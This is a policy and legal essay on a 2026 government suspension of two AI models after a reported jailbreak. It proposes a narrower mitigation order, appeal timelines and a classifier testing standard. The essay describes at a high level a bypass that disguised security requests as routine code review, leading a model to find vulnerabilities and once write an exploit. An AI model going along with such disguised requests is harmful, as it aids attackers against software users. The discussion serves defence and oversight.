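A mitigation order requires a developer to fix a specified fault by a set date while the model otherwise stays in use. The table shows what Lutnick could have sent on 12 June, using only what officials and Anthropic could have known by then. The severity scale did not exist until July, so he would have had to describe the severity in words.

| Part of the order | Model order | What happened |
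|---|---|---|
| Finding | A way of asking Fable 5 to review code makes it find vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. Amazon's report is attached. | The letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic |
| Severity | Provisionally high (CJS-3), disputed. CAISI will test by 15 June whether the bypass unlocks abilities unique to Mythos 5. | No published rating |
| Scope | Requests to Fable 5 to review code for flaws, from any user. Mythos 5 is unaffected. | Both models, for every foreign person |
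| Measure | Send those requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Search all conversations since launch for the technique. Train a classifier to block it. | A licence requirement, which led Anthropic to switch off both models |
| Deadline | Redirect requests within six hours; report on the search within 72 hours; deliver the classifier by 26 June | Immediate effect; no date for a repair |
| Test for lifting | CAISI makes 2,000 attempts with the technique and variations on it. No more than 12 give an attacker useful help. | None published |
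| Expiry | 30 June, unless the Secretary renews the order in writing on current evidence | "Until further notice" |

The model order gives Anthropic and CAISI the same 18 days that the dispute took. During that time, almost everyone would have kept Fable 5, and the defenders who used Mythos 5 would have lost nothing. Programmers could have used an older model for code review. The search would have been unusually complete, because Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic still had all its conversations.

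The redirection is the order's weak point. The bypass worked by making security work look like ordinary maintenance, so a rule that redirected only suspicious requests would have missed it. The order therefore covers all code review for flaws, harmless or not. Even so, an attacker might have worded a request so that it didn't look like code review. If CAISI had found by 15 June that the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5 and that some requests were getting past the redirection, Lutnick would have had good grounds for suspending Fable 5.

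The 12-in-2,000 limit is meant to establish a block rate above 99 percent. If attempts are independent, a classifier that let through one attempt in 100 would pass the test about 4 percent of the time. One that let through one in 200 would pass about 79 percent of the time, and a better classifier would be unlikely to fail. CAISI would have to define "useful help" before the test started. Anthropic said that in the few cases its new classifier missed, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker, and the two sides could easily disagree about which answers were too vague.

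A classifier that blocked every request would pass this test. CAISI should therefore also run a fixed set of ordinary coding requests before and after the repair and publish how many more the new classifier blocks. The Secretary could still accept a large increase for a few weeks, but he would know how the repair affected users.

### When minutes count

The best argument for a broad order is that officials may not know enough to write a narrow one. Suppose a trusted company reports that strangers can use a public model to break into hospital networks, and nobody yet understands how the jailbreak works. An order against one way of wording requests may miss ten others, while a suspension stops them all. Anthropic switched off both models in less than five hours in June, and a careful technical order could have taken that long to draft. A suspension can also be lifted later, but nobody can undo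 the theft of patient records.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose a shutdown costs users $50 million a day and the jailbreak, if the report is right, would let attackers do $2 billion of damage a day. A one-day shutdown is then worth its cost if the report has more than a 2.5 percent chance of being right. But if a narrow order costing $5 million a day would prevent 90 percent of the damage, the full shutdown would prevent only $200 million more damage and cost $45 million more. To justify the full shutdown, officials would then need to put the chance that the report is right above 22.5 percent.

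The same reasoning explains why a broad order should last only a short time. If officials first put the risk at 30 percent and three days of testing lower their estimate to 5 percent, the order they rightly issued on Friday does more harm than good by Monday. Officials who have shut down a famous product have little reason to announce that the danger was smaller than they thought, but an expiry date forces them to reconsider the order.

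Seventy-two hours would be a reasonable first limit for an order issued without a technical assessment. An order with that limit, counted from Lutnick's letter, would have expired late on Monday 15 June, the day Anthropic's staff first met officials at the department. Lutnick would probably have needed to renew it, which would have been fine if he had given his reasons in writing. By the second renewal, he should have had CAISI's results or an explanation of why there were none. The period should pause while a developer withholds records that testers need, because otherwise the company could wait for the order to lapse.

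The FRONTIER Act allows much more time. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and a final order issued on 27 July could have run until 25 October without renewal. The provisional order's 45 days are nearly as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead. The Act does limit these orders. The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the fault first, unless the danger was too imminent. He could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and each renewal of a final order would need a new finding based on current facts. The developer could also apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. If Anthropic had applied on 12 June, his answer would have been due on 26 June, the day he let the first partners back.

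The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. A provisional order that lapsed might never become public, although Congress would get a copy within three days. Customers should at least be told that an order exists, which part of the service it affects and when it expires.

Asking a judge first, as Anthropic suggests, could be quick. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, in which case the order normally expires after 14 days. But a judge reached on a Friday night would have no technical staff and perhaps one page of evidence. It would be safer to let the Secretary act alone for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

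### How the June controls ended

After the order, Anthropic reviewed the bypass with the government and Amazon, then trained the new classifier, which has a reported block rate of over 99 percent. Anthropic says CAISI's testers thought as highly of the old safeguards as of the new ones, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier removed a real danger or gave both sides a way to end the dispute. CAISI's results could settle this, but the government has not published them.

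The models came back in stages, first Mythos 5 for the listed partners and then Fable 5 in Anthropic's own products. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow as quickly as possible. Usage was capped at half the normal weekly level until 7 July. Anthropic's wording suggests the cap was a pricing decision, since subscribers would pay for Fable 5 with usage credits after that date, though The Next Web described it as part of a gradual rollout.

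Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 more slowly than it legally had to. On 30 June it said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence for any of them. It reported that access to both models was restored the next day. Officials can therefore keep some control over a model after they withdraw an order, because a company that has just been through a suspension may well ask for permission it does not legally need.

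Anthropic promised to reduce the extra false alarms that the new classifier caused in ordinary coding. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1* reports the company's claim that an improved system in September produced fewer. Anthropic had already narrowed another classifier that blocked too much harmless biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

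Developers need this freedom because a classifier built in a hurry will usually block too much. But each change could let the original jailbreak work again. A mitigation order should require the developer to repeat the test for lifting the order whenever it loosens the relevant classifier during the following year, and to send CAISI the result. The developer would not need CAISI's permission for the change, but it would need a record that the old jailbreak still failed.

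### Whom the June terms bind

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments, which it said reflected both existing work and new proposals. The government may therefore have gained less than the list suggests.

| Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | How early, and who decides which models qualify |
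| Tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share new safeguards for testing | What counts as "significant", and how many hours or days Anthropic has |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint security research | How much of either |
| Work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry | What it would contain, and by when |

According to The Next Web, Lutnick listed the terms as detecting and addressing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity. His list overlaps with Anthropic's, but only Anthropic's includes joint research. The difference matters because Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments. With no deadline for reporting a jailbreak, for example, he and Anthropic could disagree about whether a three-day delay was a breach.

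The terms bind only Anthropic. If researchers found the same bypass in a Google or OpenAI model, that company would have no obligations under them. The main sanction for Anthropic is another suspension, which is far too heavy a response to a late report. The European Commission can at least turn a provider's offer into a formal decision and fine the provider for breaking it, but the decision would also bind only the company that made the offer.

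Negotiation does have advantages. Anthropic and the department settled in 18 days, while a federal regulation usually takes months or years. The negotiators also knew the fault in detail. But a company losing sales every day will agree to things that have little to do with the fault. Computing power for government research, for example, did nothing to stop the Amazon technique, though it may be worth having. The FRONTIER Act would limit such bargaining by requiring the Secretary to lift an order once its stated criteria were met or the danger had passed. Congress should add that the criteria may concern only the fault named in the order.

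If early access and prompt reporting are good ideas, every frontier developer should have to provide them. Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers, which would also spare it costs that its competitors avoid. The Commerce Department could start by publishing the exact terms it accepted in June and proposing the useful ones as a general rule, with numbers in place of words like "quickly".

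## Appealing against an order

If a developer thinks an order goes further than the fault justifies, it needs someone other than the official who issued the order to settle the dispute. In June, Anthropic could have challenged the order at the Commerce Department itself or in the federal courts, but neither was likely to decide before the department withdrew it.

### What Anthropic could have done in June

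Under *Part 756* of the export regulations, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of the Bureau of Industry and Security may file an internal appeal asking the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to reconsider it. The rules exclude several kinds of decision, such as new regulations and civil penalties, but do not mention letters like Lutnick's. Anthropic had 45 days to file, until 27 July. The Under Secretary could refuse a hearing. He had to give written reasons for his decision, but his only deadline was "a reasonable time". The order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless he agreed to suspend it.

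The Under Secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the suspension before Congress in July. He reports to Lutnick, who signed the letter. An official in that position can correct an oversight but is unlikely to tell his superior that the danger was never serious.

A company that loses its case within an agency can usually go to court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how agencies make decisions. The Act lets judges set aside a decision that is unlawful or "arbitrary", which roughly means that the agency ignored important evidence or gave reasons that don't support its conclusion. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from this kind of review, with narrow exceptions, and from the Act's rules on notice, hearings and licences. Such an exemption dates back at least to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the National Academies noted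 was the only major export-control statute to contain one. Because of the exemption, Anthropic could not simply have argued in court that Lutnick's reasoning was poor.

It could still have argued that he acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave him. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed such a claim under the 1979 Act in *Dart v. United States* (1988). But the challenger has to show that the official broke a specific prohibition, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared these claims to a "Hail Mary pass" (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*).

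Anthropic had some grounds for challenging the order. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his order covered foreigners from every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it, which helps a company whose customers never receive the weights. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can still copy a model's abilities by distillation. Lutnick had also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Because both sides have respectable arguments, the challenger, who has to prove a clear violation, will probably lose.

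The exemption doesn't bar constitutional claims either. The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond when it takes someone's property or liberty. Anthropic could have pointed to its contracts with American customers, but government lawyers would probably have answered that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade, as the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904). Anthropic could also have claimed under the First Amendment that Lutnick was punishing it for its views, but this would have been hard to prove because Amazon had reported an actual fault. Either claim would have started in a federal district court. Judge Griffith of the D.C. Circuit sent a challenge to export sanctions to that level in *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010).

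Anthropic does not appear to have used any of these routes. It complied, objected in public and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 export-control statute. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court has therefore ruled on whether the Commerce Department may use export controls this way.

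### Ralls and TikTok

The best precedent for Anthropic is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace used by the Navy. After a review by CFIUS, the interagency committee on foreign investment, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the judges held that they could still review how he had reached it. They ruled that due process entitled Ralls to know what the government was deciding, see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The government did not have to disclose classified evidence.

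If Amazon's report was unclassified, *Ralls* suggests that Lutnick should have given it to Anthropic. But the ruling is of limited use against a suspension. The judges did not question whether wind farms near a naval range were dangerous, and they left the President free to make the same decision again after a fairer procedure. They also ruled almost 22 months after his order.

Government lawyers would rely on *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose its American distribution. The justices gave substantial respect to the government's prediction that China might exploit American users' data. A judge could show the same respect for Lutnick's prediction that foreign military intelligence might get hold of Mythos 5.

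However, the justices in *TikTok* were reviewing an Act of Congress with a long public record, and they said they had not relied on the classified evidence. Lutnick had published no record. Some of the June dispute also required no prediction. A court can have someone test whether Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the same exploit as a jailbroken Fable 5, and that test requires no expertise in foreign affairs.

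### The supply-chain cases

Anthropic did sue over an earlier government measure. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government was cutting ties with the company, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic filed in two courts on 9 March, one for each statute, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
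|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Interim relief | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first, because the government showed no urgency | Prompt notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |
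| Latest state | Permanent injunction | Request for rehearing by the full court, undecided on 20 November |

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions she was reviewing. A few days before those actions, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Lin concluded that Hegseth had retaliated against the company for criticizing the government. She was also able to find the designation arbitrary because the Administrative Procedure Act applied to it. The claim that officials had acted wholly beyond their powers, which would have been the most useful one against Lutnick, failed even before her.

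The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the statute for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, observes that the government needed to win in only one court. Defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of covered work, whatever the California court decided.

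On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before finding its reasons (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

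The September ruling matters most for future export-control challenges in Washington, where Legion sued. It allows the government to act first and explain itself promptly afterwards. If Anthropic is right about how little Lutnick's letter explained, the letter might have failed even that lenient test. A court would probably also expect more justification from Lutnick than from the Pentagon, because the Pentagon was choosing what it and its contractors would buy, while Lutnick stopped a company from serving its other customers.

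### The European route

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product checks. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. Before it acts, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it may skip this step, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. A European official could have acted as fast as Lutnick did, but would have had to tell the company the exact reason, which Lutnick's letter did not make clear.

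A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The AI Act also lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Companies can challenge only measures with legal effect, which leaves some doubt about whether they can challenge the Commission's formal "requests". The court would probably accept such a challenge because refusing a request can lead to a fine, but nobody has yet tested this.

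Filing a case does not suspend the measure. The General Court's president can suspend it if the company has a serious argument, faces serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and has interests that outweigh the public's. He may do so even before the Commission has replied. But European judges rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. In November 2023, ByteDance asked for relief from its duties under a different digital law, and the president refused 85 days later. So although European companies have a much stronger right to be given reasons than Anthropic had, they are not much more likely to get a model back quickly.

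### What the American bills would add

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could request a hearing and ask for an order to be lifted, but both requests would go to the department that issued the order. Court review would be easier to get than it was in June. The 2018 export-control law exempts only functions under that law from ordinary court review for arbitrary decisions. Unless Congress excluded it, that review would apply to orders under the FRONTIER Act, shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act and NSA recommendations that bind developers under Gottheimer's bill.

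The sponsors should not rely on this default. Ordinary review has no deadline, and judges often spend months deciding whether an agency's action is final enough to challenge. It also would not apply to another export-control letter. Congress could close that gap with one sentence making any order that restricts a frontier model appealable in the same way, whatever statute the government uses.

Informal pressure is harder to appeal against than an order. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so it had no decision to appeal against. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, mentions no route for contesting a decision under Executive Order 14409. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or restrict a model in writing, with a statement that the developer may refuse. The developer could then use the request as evidence in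 court if officials later punished it for refusing.

### Who may appeal, and who decides

Developers may not want to appeal, even though they are the obvious people to do so. Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's goodwill for every later model and was already in a negotiation. Legion had less to lose by suing. The existing internal appeal is open to anyone directly affected, and a new law should keep it open to American customers. Foreign customers are harder to include because people outside the United States generally can't invoke its constitution. A statute could still let foreign customers, such as a hospital in Berlin, submit evidence of harm.

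Fable 5 had so many users that the law would have to prevent thousands of separate cases. One court should hear all challenges to an order together. The developer would contest the order itself, and customers could ask for a narrow exception, such as continued access for a company using the model to repair its own software.

Courts already accept that people can sue over harm caused by someone else's predictable reaction to a government action. Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for Americans too was a predictable result of the order's nationality test, so Legion could answer a government objection that its real complaint was with Anthropic.

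An internal reviewer is the fastest choice and has the staff to repeat a test, but Kessler's position shows that such a reviewer may lack independence. Technical experts from outside the department would be more independent. Aviation already uses outside review. When the FAA declares an emergency and immediately suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board has five days to answer and 60 days to decide the whole appeal. Under the same deadlines, Anthropic would have had an answer on the emergency question by 19 June.

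Many judges don't understand language models, as critics of court review say, but judges already decide disputes about drug patents and bridge failures with the help of experts. Some questions in June were simple, such as whether the government had attached its evidence and whether the order covered a model in which nobody had reported a fault. For the harder questions, a panel of three specialists could run the disputed tests and report to the judge on what the bypass could do. The judge would then decide whether the law allowed the order. CAISI should supply its records but not the panellists, because they would be checking their own agency's work.

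### Reasons and secret evidence

The government should have to send brief written reasons with the order and full reasons within 72 hours. This would force officials to decide what they are worried about before they act, and it would fix their reasons at the time of the decision. In the supply-chain litigation, the judges and the former officials spent much of their effort on when the Pentagon had written its explanation. If officials find a better reason later, they should issue a new order based on it, and the first order should be judged on what they knew when they issued it.

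Others affected by the order need to see it too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that keeping these letters private leaves the rest of the industry guessing. Legion and everyone else could not read the June letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, four days into the shutdown.

Classified evidence makes an appeal harder. The export regulations already let the government show such evidence to a judge alone. That protects the secret, but a judge who hears only one side can easily miss a mistake that an engineer would quickly notice. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue for the excluded party in closed hearings. These advocates usually can't speak freely with that party after reading the secret material, so an advocate could not ask Anthropic's engineers whether a claimed attack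 would work.

Letting the developer's own cleared lawyers and engineers take part would work better. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon granted after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A new developer could not get one during a dispute. Companies that expect to fall under the rules should be able to apply in advance, and the court should keep a few cleared independent experts on call for those that have not applied.

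A jailbreak's wording can be dangerous even when it isn't classified, so it is reasonable to worry that an appeal could leak it. The judge can seal the wording and hear that part of the case in private. Each additional reader still adds some risk, but the June letter reached the press within days without any court seeing it, and American courts handle secret wiretap applications every week.

### How closely to check, and what to do meanwhile

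A judge also needs to know how far to defer to the official who issued the order. A badly mistaken order can survive if she can ask only whether the official violated the Constitution, but if she decides everything afresh, she takes over the regulator's job. A law could set a different standard of review for each kind of question. The judge would decide measurable facts on the evidence, with the panel's help, and ask whether the official had a reasonable explanation for rejecting a narrower order. She would largely defer to the government on what foreign intelligence services intend to do.

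In June, this might have produced a split result. The judge might have accepted that Chinese military intelligence wanted Mythos 5, but found that the reported bypass did not give access to its special abilities and that nobody had explained why partners in the United States had to lose the model.

Interim relief matters more than the final ruling when an order may last only weeks. American courts weigh the applicant's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it faces, the harm to others and the public interest. When the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic relief in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The balance would have been different in an appeal over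 Fable 5, because the shutdown also hurt millions of users. But if a judge restored a dangerous model by mistake, she could not undo an attack that resulted.

She can impose restrictions short of a full shutdown. In June she could have replaced the suspension with the terms of a mitigation order without first settling how serious the bypass was.

An appeal need not slow officials down in an emergency if the order takes effect at once and stays in force until a judge changes it. A developer would then gain nothing by appealing just to buy time. Congress has accepted this arrangement for secret surveillance, where the Attorney General can approve an emergency wiretap alone but must apply to a judge within seven days. Officials would still have to spend some hours with lawyers while they were dealing with the fault, which is a reason to have people other than CAISI's testers prepare the government's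 case.

If the order turns out to be wrong, the judge should cancel it and forbid the government to reissue it on the same evidence. Compensation is more difficult because federal law generally protects the government from damages for discretionary decisions. Successful challengers can sometimes recover legal fees, but among businesses the main fee statute covers only those with a net worth of up to $7 million and no more than 500 employees, so it might help a start-up but not Anthropic. A developer earning $50 billion a year from a suspended model would lose about $2.5 billion in 18 days, and officials who feared a bill of that size might hesitate in a real emergency. As a fair compromise, the government would pay every successful challenger's legal costs, but pay for other losses only when officials knew that their evidence was false or refused to look at the developer's. Congress should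 cap payments for those other losses.

### An appeal within 18 days

An appeal against the June order would have been almost useless, judging by how long real cases have taken. The table shows the time that several procedures took or allow, and the date each period would have ended if it had begun on 12 June.

| Procedure | Days | End date, counted from 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| California court grants Anthropic interim relief, from filing | 17 | 29 June |
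| D.C. Circuit refuses Anthropic interim relief, from its motion | 28 | 10 July |
| Supreme Court decides *TikTok*, from accepting the case | 30 | 12 July |
| Time allowed to file an internal export-control appeal | 45 | 27 July |
| EU General Court refuses ByteDance interim relief | 85 | 5 September |
| California court's final ruling, from filing | 171 | 30 November |
| D.C. Circuit's ruling, from filing | 200 | 29 December |

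Only the first would have ended before Lutnick withdrew the order, and only by a day. If Anthropic had spent the weekend writing its complaint and filed on Monday 15 June, the same 17 days would have run until 2 July.

The *TikTok* case shows that judges can move quickly when they face a deadline. The Supreme Court ruled a week after hearing the arguments, two days before the ban took effect. A statute could set a similar deadline for every suspension.

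| Day | Proposed step | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday 12 June) | The order takes effect, with brief reasons and the unclassified evidence | The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 10 pm |
| 1 (Saturday) | The developer and customers apply for interim relief; cleared staff read the secret evidence | Sacks published his account on X |
| 3 (Monday 15 June) | The government completes its reasons; a judge extends, narrows or ends the order | Anthropic's staff first met officials at the Commerce Department |
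| 7 (Friday 19 June) | The technical panel reports on the disputed tests | Four House members had written to Lutnick the day before |
| 10 (Monday 22 June) | The judge rules on the order | Legion sued the next day |
| 14 (Friday 26 June) | An appeals court decides whether to suspend that ruling | The first partners regained Mythos 5 |
| 18 (Tuesday 30 June) | Any further appeal continues | Lutnick withdrew the controls |

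The hearing on day 3 fits the 72-hour limit on orders that the Secretary issues alone. If the judge ended a wrongful order that day, the developer would avoid 15 days of an 18-day suspension, or 83 percent. A final ruling on day 10 would avoid eight days, or 44 percent, and one on day 17 would avoid one day, or 6 percent. An appeal has to succeed by day 9 to avoid at least half of the suspension. The proposed final ruling just misses that deadline, so most of the benefit comes from the first hearing.

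Three days is very little time to prepare. The judge would have only Amazon's report, a short statement from each side and perhaps the first results from CAISI, so she would sometimes be wrong. She could correct a mistake when the panel reports four days later. A judge, several experts and a team of government lawyers would also have to work through a weekend, which seems acceptable for something that has happened once.

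An appeal could make more difference to a longer order. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, so a ruling against it on day 10 would end it 35 days early. A fixed timetable for appeals would be useful even when the parties settle before a ruling, because officials who will soon have to defend their evidence have a reason to check it beforehand.

Many disputes will still end before a final ruling, as Legion's did. Courts normally dismiss a case once nothing remains to decide, except when the dispute is likely to recur between the same parties and would always end too soon for a judgment. Legion's case might have qualified, since Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a small company that has its tools back has little reason to keep paying lawyers. Congress could let the developer or a customer request a ruling, to be issued within 60 days after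 an order ends, with the government paying both sides' reasonable costs. A judgment on the June order would then have been available to other developers by 29 August.
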